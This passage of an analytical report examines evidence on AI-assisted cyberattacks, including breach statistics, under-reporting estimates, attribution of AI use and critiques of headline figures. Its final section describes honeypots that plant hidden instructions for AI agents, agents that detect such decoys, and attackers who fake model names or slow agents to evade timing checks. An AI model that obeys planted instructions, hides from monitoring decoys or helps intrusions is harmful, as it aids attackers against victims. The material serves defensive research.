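The Cambridge study found a good deal of this substitution. Coding assistants replaced searches for error messages and copying from reference sheets, and users spent part of the time they saved checking the AI's code. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026), which draws on the company's casework and a customer base of more than 625,000, similarly found attackers moving faster through familiar operations, with limited evidence of entirely new kinds of attack. Criminals can still use the time they save to attack more victims,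 if there are enough worthwhile targets and enough people to handle the proceeds.

Hughes and colleagues describe some markets as saturated. Spam-site operators used AI to write more pages as their advertising income fell, which increased the competition for the same readers. Romance scammers complained that people had become more suspicious of automated messages, and that some potential victims now preferred to talk to a chatbot. Saturation probably restrains fraud more than it restrains network intrusion, because fraudsters compete for people's limited attention, whereas intruders look for unsecured systems.

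The researchers set out two scenarios for where this could lead. In the modest one, AI becomes a routine aid and the structure of cybercrime stays much the same. In the extreme one, a single person can buy a "cybercrime-gang-in-a-box", software that does the work of a whole group. The evidence they found up to July 2026 mostly fit the modest scenario, though the lone operator in Acronis' *BOSSAI* case is closer to the extreme one. If such operators become common, limits on how much each gang can handle will matter less, because there will be many more gangs.

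### Whether defenders' use of AI cancels out attackers' gains

Defenders also have AI, and could be using it to prevent as many attacks as it makes possible. Their most visible effort is searching for vulnerabilities. Epoch AI's monthly count of serious flaws reached around 1,550 in June 2026 and 2,500 in July, compared with a monthly record of about 490 before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic says its own programme has found more than 10,000 serious flaws, so many of them may not yet have been fixed or disclosed.

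A flaw that the maker finds and repairs is one that attackers can no longer use against customers who install the update. Many customers take weeks to do so. The number of published flaws that remain open at any time is roughly:

**Open flaws = new flaws per month × months needed to fix each one**

If every flaw took 43 days to fix, the median in Verizon's data, 490 new flaws a month would leave about 700 open at once, and 2,500 a month would leave about 3,600. To bring the number back to 700 at the higher rate, customers would have to install each update within about eight days. Faster discovery can therefore leave customers more exposed for a time, even if every flaw is eventually fixed. These figures don't measure any one organisation's risk, because no organisation uses all of this software and attackers exploit only a small share of published flaws.

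The announcement also helps attackers. A security update reveals which part of the program was faulty, and current models are much better at exploiting a known flaw than at discovering one. If attackers would never have found the flaw themselves, publishing it creates a risk that lasts until customers install the update. If they would soon have found it anyway, the early repair is a clear gain. As AI makes discovery easier for everyone, attackers would soon find more of these flaws anyway, which strengthens the case for finding them first. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* reports that, for this reason, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told organisations to prepare for a surge of urgent updates.

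Defenders can also use AI to detect and stop intruders. Futurescot describes the NCSC's plan for "red" agents that search an organisation's systems for weaknesses and "blue" agents that contain attacks in progress. For now this is mostly an aspiration. Martin reports that David Chismon, who helped write the agency's November post, expects AI to benefit attackers more in the short term because autonomous defence isn't yet mature enough to rely on. Some security specialists are more optimistic about conventional measures, and argue in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) that organisations can control most of the danger with established methods such as limiting what an agent may access and watching for unusual behaviour.

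The NCSC agrees that good basic security would prevent nearly everything it has seen. The surge in newly repaired flaws is therefore a poor explanation for flat breach totals, because repairing an obscure browser flaw does not protect a company whose server still has its default password. The surge also began in spring 2026, after the British business survey and Verizon's data period had ended.

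## Attacks that are never discovered, reported or published

Attacks could also increase without much change in the incident data if victims don't notice them, don't investigate, don't tell the authorities, or hire investigators who never publish their findings. Researchers have measured some of these gaps fairly well and others hardly at all.

### Where cases drop out

Nobody can directly measure how many intrusions go unnoticed. The nearest evidence comes from incident responders, who can ask victims how they found out. Mandiant, a responder owned by Google, based its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) on more than 500,000 hours of investigations it carried out in 2025. Victims detected the intrusion themselves in 52% of cases, someone outside the organisation told them in 34%, and the attacker told them in the other 14%. Nearly half of these victims might have stayed unaware for longer if nobody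 had told them.

Discovery depends heavily on what the attacker wants. A ransomware gang has to announce itself to get paid, and in 44% of Mandiant's ransomware cases the victim first heard of the intrusion from the attacker. Spies try to stay hidden, and the median time from break-in to discovery was 122 days for espionage, compared with 14 days across all cases. Intruders who used BRICKSTORM, a program that gives them lasting access, stayed for an average of 393 days, while companies typically keep system logs for only 90 days. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) also reports that attackers install BRICKSTORM on network devices that can't run standard detection software and hold little evidence for investigators. These figures cover only intrusions that someone eventually found.

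Many victims who notice a breach don't investigate it closely. In the British survey by DSIT and the Home Office, 50% of businesses said that they try, or would try, to identify the source of a breach, and 16% said that they use, or would use, a responder approved by the NCSC. Most of the businesses had not identified a breach that year, so their answers are largely about intentions. A company that restores its files without investigating counts as a victim in a survey, but nobody has looked for signs that the attacker used AI.

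Reporting to the authorities is better measured than discovery or publication. Voce and Morgan (2026) surveyed 10,593 internet users for *Cybercrime in Australia 2025*. Only 7.0% of malware victims had reported their latest incident to the police or the national reporting service. Fraud victims had the highest rate, at 13.7%. By comparison, Australians report 75% of house break-ins. The comparison is a little unfair, because the survey counted anyone who had seen signs of infection, such as programs opening by themselves, as a malware victim. Among malware victims who lost money directly, 28.6% made a report.

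British businesses also rarely report attacks to the police or Action Fraud, the national fraud-reporting service. Of those that identified a breach or attack, 40% told someone outside the organisation about the most disruptive one. Among businesses that told someone other than an IT provider or parent company, 6% went to the police and 9% to Action Fraud. At most about 6% of affected businesses (40% × 15%) therefore told either of them. But 72% of the businesses that told nobody thought the breach wasn't significant enough to report, so most of the missing reports probably concern minor incidents.

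No study has measured how often responders publish what they find. There is some evidence on disclosure by victims, because US regulators require certain organisations to report attacks publicly. A study that Moore co-wrote at the University of Tulsa compared public companies' regulatory filings with media reports and found that each source lacked many attacks that appeared in the other. Most of the AI attacks in *AI Hacking Incidents* have only one independent publisher, and many would probably be missing if that publisher had not reported them.

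### What each observer cannot see

Different observers miss different attacks. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* describes the gaps in threat intelligence, and *Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks* (Meurs, Junger and colleagues, 2025) describes the gaps in crime data. The table combines the two.

| Observer | What it can see | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Requests to their own hosted models | Open-weight models that attackers run themselves, and work done on a rival's model |
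| Incident responders | Their clients' systems | Victims who can't afford a responder or don't call one, often small firms |
| Police | Cases that victims report | Everyone else |
| Monitors of ransomware gangs' leak sites | Victims whom the gangs name in public | Most victims who pay, and those a gang chooses not to name |
| Monitors of criminal forums | Open discussion and sales of tools | Skilled groups, which rarely share their methods there |
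| Victim surveys | Incidents that respondents noticed | Undetected intrusions |

When an attacker uses several AI services, each company sees only part of the attack. OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026) describes the theft of 150 gigabytes of taxpayer and voter data between December 2025 and January 2026. The hackers used Claude and, at times, ChatGPT, so neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could have reconstructed the whole operation from its own logs. Either company might also judge the part it saw too harmless to investigate.

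Every observer in the table could miss the same attack, for example if a spy runs an open-weight model on a private server and quietly copies files from a small company.

### Estimating the number of unseen cases

When two observers keep separate lists, the overlap helps show how much both have missed. Biologists developed the method to count animals. If they mark 100 fish, and later find marks on a quarter of a new catch, the lake probably holds about 400. For two lists of attacks:

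**Estimated total = cases on list A × cases on list B ÷ cases on both**

Project Melissa, a Dutch partnership of police, prosecutors, the national cybersecurity centre and security companies, publishes data that can be used to estimate the total number of ransomware cases. According to its *Jaarbeeld Ransomware 2025*, the police knew of 65 cases that year and responders knew of 40, with 13 on both lists. The police knew of about a third of the responders' cases. If they knew of the same share of all cases, the total would be 200 (65 × 40 ÷ 13), compared with the 92 that were on at least one list.

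The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't make a victim more or less likely to be on the other. That is doubtful, since a large company with an insurance policy may be more likely both to hire a responder and to go to the police. The lists would then overlap more than they would by chance, and the estimate would be too low.

Meurs and colleagues reduced this problem by adding a third list and separating companies by size. They matched police reports, one responder's cases and leak-site entries from 2019 to 2022, and found 477 distinct Dutch ransomware attacks. With three lists, a statistical model can allow for some links between them. The researchers estimated that about 40% of attacks on large and medium-sized companies had appeared on at least one list, and that about 35% had reached the police. That second figure is much higher than the rate for cybercrime in general.

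This estimate depends on which links the model includes. For large companies, the preferred version estimates 81 unseen attacks, but the other versions tested give estimates from 72 to 169. The 57 attacks on the lists could therefore be between 25% and 44% of the total. For small companies, the estimate was too unstable to use.

A related formula by the statistician Anne Chao gives a rough figure for the AI attacks missing from *AI Hacking Incidents*. It needs only the number of cases with exactly one publisher, f₁, and the number with exactly two, f₂:

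**Estimated total = observed cases + f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂)**

Suppose there are N cases and that publishers report them independently, with an average of λ publishers per case. The expected numbers of cases with zero, one and two publishers are then Ne^(−λ), Nλe^(−λ) and N(λ²/2)e^(−λ). The expected number of unseen cases therefore equals the square of the expected number with one publisher, divided by twice the expected number with two.

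In the ledger, 201 cases have exactly one publisher (f₁) and 57 have two or more. The calculation leaves out the 31 cases known only from another database. If all 57 had exactly two publishers, the estimate of unseen cases would be 201² ÷ 114, or about 354, for a total of 258 + 354 = 612. This is the lowest total the formula can give, because any case with three or more publishers reduces f₂, which raises the estimate. If only 40 of the 57 had exactly two, the total would be 763.

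Publishers don't act independently, though, so the estimate could be too low or too high. A second security firm may write about a case only because the first one did. If that happened in 20 of the 57 cases with two publishers, the ledger really has 221 cases with one independent publisher and 37 with two, and the estimate rises to 918. In other cases, a second publisher couldn't have reported the attack, for example because one AI company held all the evidence. If 40 of the single-publisher cases would otherwise have had a second, the estimate falls to 392.

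The formula also covers only operations that had some chance of being published. It excludes any attack that the victim never noticed and that left no trace with any AI company. The figure of 612 is therefore best read as a rough estimate of how many cases publishers could have reported, and the total number of AI attacks could be higher.

### Why the blind spot would have to grow

Unseen attacks can easily explain why the known number of AI attacks is low. They are a weaker explanation for flat totals, because a constant blind spot hides the level of attacks but not their growth:

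**Recorded growth = true growth × (share visible at the end ÷ share visible at the start)**

If a constant 40% of attacks are recorded and the true number doubles from 100 to 200, the recorded number also doubles, from 40 to 80. It would stay at 40 only if the recorded share fell to 20%. If the true number quadrupled to 400, the share would have to fall to 10%.

The Dutch ransomware data show what such a change could look like. The 2024 figures come from Project Melissa's *Jaarbeeld Ransomware 2024* (2025), and the last row is calculated with the two-list formula.

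| Dutch ransomware cases | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Known to police | 101 | 65 |
| Known to responders | 45 | 40 |
| Known to both | 25 | 13 |
| Visible total | 121 | 92 |
| Share of responders' cases that police knew of | 56% | 33% |
| Estimated true total | 182 | 200 |

The visible total had already fallen from 147 in 2023, according to NL Digital Government, so the record alone suggests a steady decline. The estimate instead suggests that attacks did not fall in 2025 and that fewer victims went to the police. However, the numbers are small, and Project Melissa can match its anonymous records only approximately. Three more matches in 2025 would have reduced that year's estimate to about 163, below the 2024 figure.

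Other reporting rates have moved in different directions. The share of Australian malware victims who made an official report fell from 9.5% to 7.0% in a year, so the number of victims could have risen by 36% without any increase in the official count. Reporting rose for identity crime and did not change significantly for ransomware. Different records of the same kind of crime can also show different trends. The UK's Office for National Statistics reported that fraud offences recorded by Action Fraud fell by 4% in the year to March 2025, while cases referred by Cifas, a fraud-prevention body, rose by 10%.

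A fall in reporting to the police can't explain the flat British business survey or the American polls, because they ask people directly. DSIT and the Home Office do accept in their technical notes that undetected breaches probably make their figures too low and that badly hit organisations may decline to answer, though they have no direct evidence of the second problem. These problems could hide a surge in attacks from the surveys only if they affected a growing share of victims.

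Mandiant's evidence is mixed on whether victims are getting worse at noticing intrusions. The median time to discovery rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025, but the share of victims who detected the intrusion themselves also rose, from 43% to 52%. Mandiant attributes the longer median mainly to espionage and to North Korean workers who get jobs at foreign companies, so the mix of cases may have changed more than victims' ability to spot an intruder.

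The case that the blind spot will grow is stronger than the case that it already has. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* argues that attackers will switch from hosted models to open-weight ones if the latter become about as cost-effective, if safeguards become too restrictive, or if most attacks don't need the best models. The NCSC's findings on attack frameworks suggest that the last condition may already hold for many attacks. If attackers switched, AI companies' logs would be less complete and fewer attacks would be labelled as involving AI, but the switch would not directly affect breach totals.

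For AI to hide attacks from the totals as well, it would have to make intruders harder to detect, and there is little sign of this so far. The NCSC found the current frameworks easy to detect, and GPT-6 Astra did hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol on Irregular's evasion test. The NCSC's finding is biased, since it is less likely to notice a framework that is hard to detect. But even if some attackers have such tools, attacks with the easily detected ones should be raising the number of recorded attacks, which has apparently gone up since September.

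Espionage is the main exception, because its victims often learn of an intrusion months later. At Mandiant's median of 122 days to discovery, half of the eventually discovered espionage intrusions that began on 1 September 2026 would still be unknown at the end of December. A real rise in AI-assisted spying that autumn could therefore still be mostly missing from the record.

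## Telling whether an attack used AI

Investigators called in by a victim still have to work out whether the attacker used AI. The victim's systems rarely contain direct proof, because the model usually runs on the attacker's computer or an AI company's servers, and the victim receives only commands and files that a person could also have produced. The table ranks the available evidence roughly from strongest to weakest.

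| Evidence | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Provider logs | What a user asked a hosted model to do | An authorised tester may make the same requests as a criminal, and a request doesn't prove that anyone used the answer |
| Prompts or project files from the attacker's machines | How the attacker set up and instructed the model | The files may describe work that never reached a victim |
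| Malware that calls a model | That the program uses AI while it runs | The AI may add nothing to the attack |
| Style of the code | That a model probably wrote some of it | People write and copy similar code, and an attacker can tidy it |
| Speed and persistence | That software probably chose the next step | Ordinary scripts are fast too, and an attacker can add delays |

Provider logs are the strongest evidence of whether an attack used AI because they contain the attacker's requests. According to *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, Google can also compare its Gemini logs with malware from real incidents, which links the attacker's requests to the malware used against the victim.

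Outsiders can't easily check such logs, though. Anthropic's report disclosing the GTG-1002 campaign included no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that other defenders can search for in their own systems. Some experts argued that nobody should trust the account without these indicators, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Why ‘AI-Powered’ Cyber-Attacks Are Not a Serious Threat …Yet*. The omission made the account hard to verify, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic misread its logs.

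Malware that calls a language model leaves little doubt that an attack used AI, but it can still be poor evidence of how much AI helped the attackers. The Russian state hacking group Fancy Bear targeted Ukraine with LameHug, a program that used a language model to help with reconnaissance and collecting documents. CrowdStrike found no meaningful gain in effectiveness over traditional malware, as Palmer (2026) reports in *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike*.

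Code style is weaker evidence because so many programmers now use AI. An attacker who copies a script from the internet may be using code that a model wrote for somebody else.

Speed and persistence are harder still to interpret. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* describes an intrusion at a British school that the security firm Bitdefender investigated in 2026. The attacker, an affiliate of the 3AM ransomware group, took minutes to move from one task to the next. But when a command failed, the next attempt came 40 to 101 seconds later, whether the attacker had changed one detail or rewritten the whole command. A person would normally need longer to rewrite a command than to change one detail. Another command used settings that didn't match the manufacturer's documentation, a typical mistake for an AI model writing from memory. Baciu concluded that a person was probably choosing the tasks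 while a model handled the retries.

Bitdefender could not get access to the attacker's machine, so it couldn't identify the model or rule out that a person was copying commands to and from a chatbot. A day later, the summary line of Woollacott's news article *Cyber researchers issue warning over 'hybrid AI' ransomware capabilities* (2026) described "AI-automated attacks", which leaves out both the human operator and Bitdefender's uncertainty.

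Investigators can also agree on the facts of an attack but label it differently. Baciu distinguishes AI-generated attacks, in which a model writes the malware; AI-assisted attacks, in which human programmers use AI to work faster; and AI-operated attacks, in which a model runs the intrusion. Investigators can use code style as evidence of whether a person or a model wrote the software, and timing as evidence of which one operated it. A count of "AI attacks" could include all three kinds or only one.

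### How a marker's errors distort a count

If few attacks use AI, even a fairly good marker of AI use can flag mostly attacks that didn't use it. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 attacks, 100 used AI. A marker appears in 70% of those 100 (its sensitivity) and in 15% of the other 900 (its false-positive rate). It therefore flags 70 attacks that used AI and 135 that didn't, so only about a third of the flagged attacks used AI.

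In general, if p is the share of attacks that use AI, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate:

**Share of flagged attacks that used AI = s × p ÷ [s × p + f × (1 − p)]**

An investigator could require two markers instead of one. If both markers have the same error rates and their errors are independent, both appear in 49% of AI attacks (0.7²) and 2.25% of other attacks (0.15²). The table compares the two rules.

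| Attacks that use AI (invented) | Flagged with one marker | Share of those that used AI | Flagged with two markers | Share of those that used AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20.5% | 34% | 6.9% | 71% |
| 20% | 26.0% | 54% | 11.6% | 84% |
| 50% | 42.5% | 82% | 25.6% | 96% |

When 10% of attacks use AI, the loose rule gives twice the true share and the strict rule gives about two-thirds of the true share, so two competent firms using different rules could examine the same attacks and publish figures that differ by a factor of three. The markers are unlikely to be independent, since a tidy human programmer may both label every step and number every draft. Requiring two markers would therefore remove fewer false positives than the table suggests.

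With these error rates, the loose rule overstates AI use when the true share is below one-third and understates it when the share is higher. It also understates growth. If AI use doubles from 10% to 20% of attacks, the flagged share rises by only 27%.

A change in investigators' attitudes can have the opposite effect. If publicity makes them more likely to see AI in ambiguous evidence, and their false-positive rate rises from 15% to 28%, they flag 57% more attacks as using AI even though AI use hasn't changed.

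### The claims that AI is behind 80% or 84% of ransomware

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) gave the best-known high estimate, reporting that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks in 2023–2024. Its four researchers came from the MIT Sloan School of Management and Safe Security, a cybersecurity company that employs two of them. They linked 2,272 of 2,811 recorded incidents (80.83%) to "AI-enabled" criminal groups.

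If the researchers considered a group AI-enabled, they counted all of its attacks without requiring evidence that each one used AI. The 2,272 incidents are the combined total for eight groups, and LockBit alone accounts for 815. Removing LockBit would reduce the share of incidents counted as AI-enabled from 81% to 52%.

The evidence about the groups was also sometimes thin. For Akira, which accounted for 314 attacks, the paper cites a web page whose title describes the group as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", a prediction about the year after those attacks took place. The paper also gives WannaCry and NotPetya as examples of AI-powered attacks, but both date from 2017, years before language models could help attackers.

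The total of 2,811 exactly equals the number of attacks in 2024 by the ten groups in one of the paper's tables. The calculation apparently leaves out other ransomware groups, although the incident responder S-RM dealt with 58 different groups that year, according to DLA Piper's *Key takeaways from the S-RM Cyber Incident Insights Report 2026* (2026). Two of the ten groups, Play and Medusa, account for all 539 incidents that the researchers did not link to AI. Yet the table's heading describes all ten as associated with AI, and by that definition the share would have been 100%.

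Several prominent security researchers dismissed the claim, and MIT temporarily withdrew the paper. Infosecurity Magazine objected that Siegel and colleagues seemed to assume that any group known to use AI for anything also used it to create malware. David Sancho of the security firm Trend Micro argued similarly in Tech Monitor, noting that the most capable gangs already had experienced programmers. This objection to the method is sound, but the critics' broader doubts about autonomous attacks are less convincing now. The critics expected attackers to depend on commercial models that the provider could switch off, and attackers have since gained much better open-weight models.

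The 84% figure comes from a survey by Semperis, which sells protection for identity systems, the software that controls who can log in to what. CBS News gave it as a share of attacks in its headline but as a share of surveyed victims in its first sentence. Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report* (2026) uses the phrase "84% of attacks weaponized AI in some way".

The share of victims who saw AI in an attack can be much higher than the share of attacks that used it. The survey described in *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees' homes and families* (Pogorelec, 2026) covered 1,200 IT and security professionals, all at organisations that had suffered at least one successful ransomware attack. Of these organisations, 69% had suffered several such attacks within a year. Suppose 100 victims each suffered three attacks, and 84 of them saw AI in only one of the three. AI would have affected 84% of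 the victims but only 28% of the attacks.

"In some way" also covers two different situations. Semperis reports that 40% of respondents were victims of an AI-based ransomware attack, and that 44% said attackers had exploited the organisation's own AI agents or systems. The two figures add up to exactly 84%, so the headline figure may be their sum. In the second case, AI may be only the target, because a criminal can steal files by manipulating a company's chatbot without using any AI of their own. If the headline figure is a sum, fewer than half of the victims reported what most readers would call an AI attack.

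### What practitioners report and what they believe

IBM's annual study of data breaches gives much lower figures. Its announcement for Britain, *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026), reports that 22% of UK organisations had experienced AI-generated attacks, although the title refers to a share of breaches. Worldwide, the share of organisations was more than one in four. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, collected the data from 602 organisations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. IBM doesn't say how many of them were British or how they established that AI was involved.

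In IBM's data, deepfake impersonation made up 45% of the AI-enabled attacks, malware 19% and phishing 17%. If those shares apply worldwide, only about 5% of the organisations reported AI-enabled malware (19% of a quarter). Much of IBM's figure therefore has little to do with hacking tests, which don't measure how well a model can imitate a chief executive's voice.

IBM also reports that AI-driven attacks rose by 56% in a year. This is better evidence of a trend than comparing different companies' surveys, but there could be a similar increase if respondents became more willing to blame AI, as in the invented example above.

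The 89% rise that CrowdStrike reported has a different weakness. Palmer says the figure covers attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries", so the label seems to describe the attacker, much as it did in the MIT paper. If a gang that carries out 100 attacks a year starts using a chatbot to translate its emails, the count could rise by 100 even if the gang's intrusions stay the same.

Other surveys ask about AI's effect, which is much harder for a victim to judge. The security company Proofpoint surveyed 953 cybersecurity professionals in 12 countries for *65% of Organisations Affected by Ransomware Say AI Made Attacks More Effective* (2026). The victims could not compare their attack with the same attack carried out without AI, and many probably judged by how convincing the deceptive message looked. When asked why the attack got past their defences, 40% said the message had seemed legitimate, but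 a skilled human writer could also produce such a message. Proofpoint's chief strategy officer, Ryan Kalember, said that AI "hasn't fundamentally changed ransomware" but had materially improved the attacks that lead to it, according to Palmer's *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness* (2026).

Some surveys measure only opinion. Halcyon, which sells protection against ransomware, commissioned a survey of about 100 security chiefs and found that 78% thought AI had made ransomware attacks more effective. In Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), 87% of security leaders said AI was significantly increasing the number of threats they faced. Security chiefs may hold these views because of news coverage or a colleague's experience, without having seen an AI attack.

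The results of the same two surveys closely match their sponsors' interests. Only 6% of Halcyon's respondents believed that AI had improved their defences, whereas 96% of Darktrace's said defensive AI significantly improved their security. Halcyon wants customers to doubt the tools they already have, and Darktrace sells defensive AI. The questions and samples differed, so both companies may have reported their results accurately, but a 90-point gap suggests that opinion surveys are a poor way to measure what AI does.

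| Source | Figure | What it measures | What links it to AI | Experience or belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siegel and colleagues | 81% | Attacks by ten ransomware groups | The group is on a list of AI users | Neither, the researchers classified groups |
| Semperis | 84% | Ransomware victims, or attacks | AI used "in some way", apparently including attacks on the victim's AI | Reported experience |
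| IBM | 22% in the UK | Organisations with breaches | The organisation says the attack was AI-generated | Reported experience |
| Palmer, on CrowdStrike | Up 89% | Attacks that CrowdStrike tracks | The attacker is "AI-enabled" | Neither, CrowdStrike classified attackers |
| Proofpoint | 65% | Ransomware victims | The victim says AI made the attack more effective | Experience of the attack, belief about AI's effect |
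| Halcyon | 78% | Security chiefs | They think AI makes ransomware more effective | Belief |
| Darktrace | 87% | Security leaders | They say AI is increasing threats | Belief |

### AI use that investigators miss

Strict standards of proof produce the opposite error, missing attacks that did use AI. Some of the best-documented cases are known in detail only because investigators reached the attacker's own systems. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* gives two examples. The security firm Gambit Security got into an attacker's private servers and found the project folder, the standing instructions for Claude Code, and a file listing what the agent was allowed to do. Check Point Research monitored the infrastructure behind a malicious program called VoidLink while its creator was still developing it. The researchers used internal documents and code to reconstruct when and how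 the developer had used AI.

Investigators rarely get access to an attacker's files, and a victim can't provide it. Suppose 300 of 1,000 attacks use AI and investigators reach the attacker's files in 2% of cases. If they accept no other proof, they will confirm six AI attacks, or 0.6% of the total instead of 30%. That number would double if they reached the files in 4% of cases, even if AI use stayed the same. The confirmed cases would also be unrepresentative, because attackers whose files investigators can reach are probably less careful than most.

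Victims' systems may hold little for investigators to examine. In the 3AM case, apart from the program that encrypted the files, the attacker worked almost entirely with tools that were already on the school's computers or freely available to anyone. In an earlier Bitdefender analysis of about 700,000 security incidents, 84% of the severe attacks also involved tools built into the victim's systems. An attacker who works this way leaves less code whose style could reveal that a model wrote it, so investigators have to rely more on timing.

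Attackers can easily disguise timing by slowing an agent to a human pace, and a better model might learn to do this itself. Attackers could also fake signs of AI, perhaps to mislead investigators about who carried out the attack. Investigators probably miss AI use most often among skilled groups that run open-weight models on their own machines.

### Comparisons that survive the errors

Estimates of how often attacks use AI can be far too high when researchers classify whole groups of attackers or ask victims for their impressions, but they are almost certainly far too low when researchers accept only recovered files or provider logs as evidence.

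The confirmed cases in the ledger *AI Hacking Incidents* are still a reasonable minimum count. Adding cases where firms inferred AI use from code style would make the total a best guess, because some of those inferences will be wrong.

Changes over time are informative when the same observer applies the same rule throughout. They are better evidence of direction than of size, because false positives dilute real growth and greater suspicion can create apparent growth. The most convincing changes are too large for any plausible shift in attitudes to explain. Figures from different sources can't form a trend, so the MIT paper's 80% and the Semperis survey's 84% don't show a four-point rise, and IBM's 22% doesn't show that either figure has fallen.

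Comparisons within one AI company's logs are also reliable, because the users are already known to have been working with AI. Anthropic found that banned users sought help with malware far more often than with moving through a victim's network. This finding doesn't depend on any forensic marker, though it describes only the users Anthropic caught.

Unlabelled totals avoid the problem altogether, because they don't depend on anyone recognising AI.

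## Measurements that would separate the explanations

If AI models keep improving, each explanation for the gap predicts different results in data that researchers could collect, except where an asterisk in the table marks a prediction that another explanation shares. The last column covers tests in which strong models attack a network with active defenders.

| Explanation | Unlabelled totals | Labelled counts | Severe incidents | Time from disclosure of a flaw to its exploitation | Results on defended networks |
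|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests overstate ability | Flat* | Rising* | Flat* | Little change* | Most attacks fail |
| Slow adoption | Flat, then rising | Low, then rising | Flat, then rising | Little change, then shorter | Many succeed* |
| Limits other than hacking skill | Flat* | Rising* | Flat* | Shorter* | Many succeed* |
| Undiscovered attacks | Flat* | Low* | Flat at first, with more cases found later | Little recorded change* | Many succeed unnoticed |
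| AI use not recognised | Rising | Low* | Rising | Shorter* | Many succeed* |

Two of the explanations, that tests exaggerate AI's hacking ability and that something other than hacking skill limits attacks, predict the same results in the first three columns, which cover most of the published data. They predict different results in the last two. A gang that can't negotiate with more victims may still exploit a new flaw sooner. But if a model does well in tests and fails against real defenders, hiring more negotiators won't help. Slow adoption differs from both explanations mainly in when it predicts a change, so a short run of flat data can't rule it out. Different explanations may also hold for different kinds of crime.

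### Decoys that recognise AI agents

A honeypot is a decoy system with no legitimate users, so anyone who connects to it is probably an intruder. Honeypots can help estimate the share of attempts that use AI without depending on a victim to notice or report anything.

*LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes a decoy that Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, built to catch AI agents. It looks like a badly secured server and shows visitors text containing a hidden instruction. An AI agent may obey the instruction, but an ordinary bot can't read it and a person would probably ignore it. The decoy also times the reply. The researchers' own test agents typically answered within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds to read and type. Most ordinary bots were as fast as the agents, so speed helps distinguish an agent from a person but not from an ordinary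 bot.

By December 2025, the dashboard of Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* showed 16.6 million interactions. It listed 14 "potential AI agents" that had obeyed the hidden instruction, three of which had also passed the timing test. There were probably fewer than 14 attackers, because the dashboard listed only seven internet addresses for these cases, and ten of the cases came from just three addresses.

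In early 2026, after more than 21 million connection attempts, the totals were still 14 and three, according to Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They concluded that autonomous hacking agents existed but were not yet a significant force. The totals support the explanation that adoption was slow until then, but the decoy mostly attracted opportunistic scanning of low-value targets and does not detect attackers who use AI only as an assistant.

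A more serious problem is that newer models are better at rejecting hidden instructions. If the share of agents that obey fell from 50% to 5%, the number of agents could grow tenfold without changing the count. Anyone who runs such a decoy over several years therefore needs to test it regularly with known agents and correct for the share it misses:

**Estimated agents = agents flagged ÷ share of test agents flagged**

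Amazon runs a much larger network of decoys called MadPot. *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) describes one decoy that posed as a server offering tools to AI models. The tools were fake and unique to the decoy. An intruder read their descriptions, chose a suitable one within 348 milliseconds and then carried out 94 actions without a syntax error. *Профессия хакера тоже под угрозой автоматизации* (Antipov, 2026) reports that about a quarter of the actions came less than half a second apart, and that the longest pauses, of 30 to 68 seconds, coincided with changes of tactic.

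Amazon had only "moderate confidence" that the intruder was an autonomous agent, because a carefully written script could be as fast. But a script would not normally be able to use tools its author had never seen. The ability to use unfamiliar tools is therefore a better test than speed, and it also works on agents that ignore hidden instructions.

One probable agent is too few to estimate a rate, even though Amazon's MadPot records about two billion interactions a day. Attempts to exploit known flaws in AI software rose by about 800% between the first and third quarters of 2026, from 680,000 to 6.2 million, but these were attacks on AI systems, whatever tools the attackers used. The 80% rise in attempts against other technologies is more useful here. It suggests that attackers were becoming busier before October, although Amazon would need to publish the number of attempts per decoy to rule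 out an effect from growth in its decoy network.

The newest decoys try to identify which model is attacking. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, built fake services that withhold something valuable until the visitor supplies revealing information. One service asks the agent to name its model during the connection procedure, then requires short written explanations before it will release any credentials. If the agent doesn't give a believable name, the researchers compare its writing with samples from known models. They measure how well any one request separates attackers as follows:

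**Discriminative power = average difference between the answers of two attacker set-ups**

The scale runs from 0, if every set-up gives the same range of answers, to 1, if the set-ups' answers never overlap. Other probes identify the scaffold, for example by delaying the reply to a request and measuring how long the agent waits before it stops.

In laboratory tests, the method picked the right model out of 15 with at least 90% accuracy on two decoys, and the right scaffold out of four in 92% of runs. When the researchers told agents to give a false name, the names became unreliable, but the agents' writing still helped identify the model. The method chooses from a fixed list of candidates, so it could misidentify an attacker using an unlisted model. Attackers can also train or instruct agents to avoid decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite an agent that recognised 97% of open-source honeypots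 when its instructions included clues, compared with 19% without them.

If the method works outside the laboratory, it could help test two explanations. A growing share of open-weight models among the agents caught would mean that AI companies' logs were missing more of the activity. If most agents ran on year-old models, slow adoption of the strongest models would be a better explanation than exaggerated tests. Mittelsteadt and colleagues also suggest giving decoys defences of varying difficulty, so that researchers can see how far real attackers' agents get and compare the results with scores from cyber ranges.

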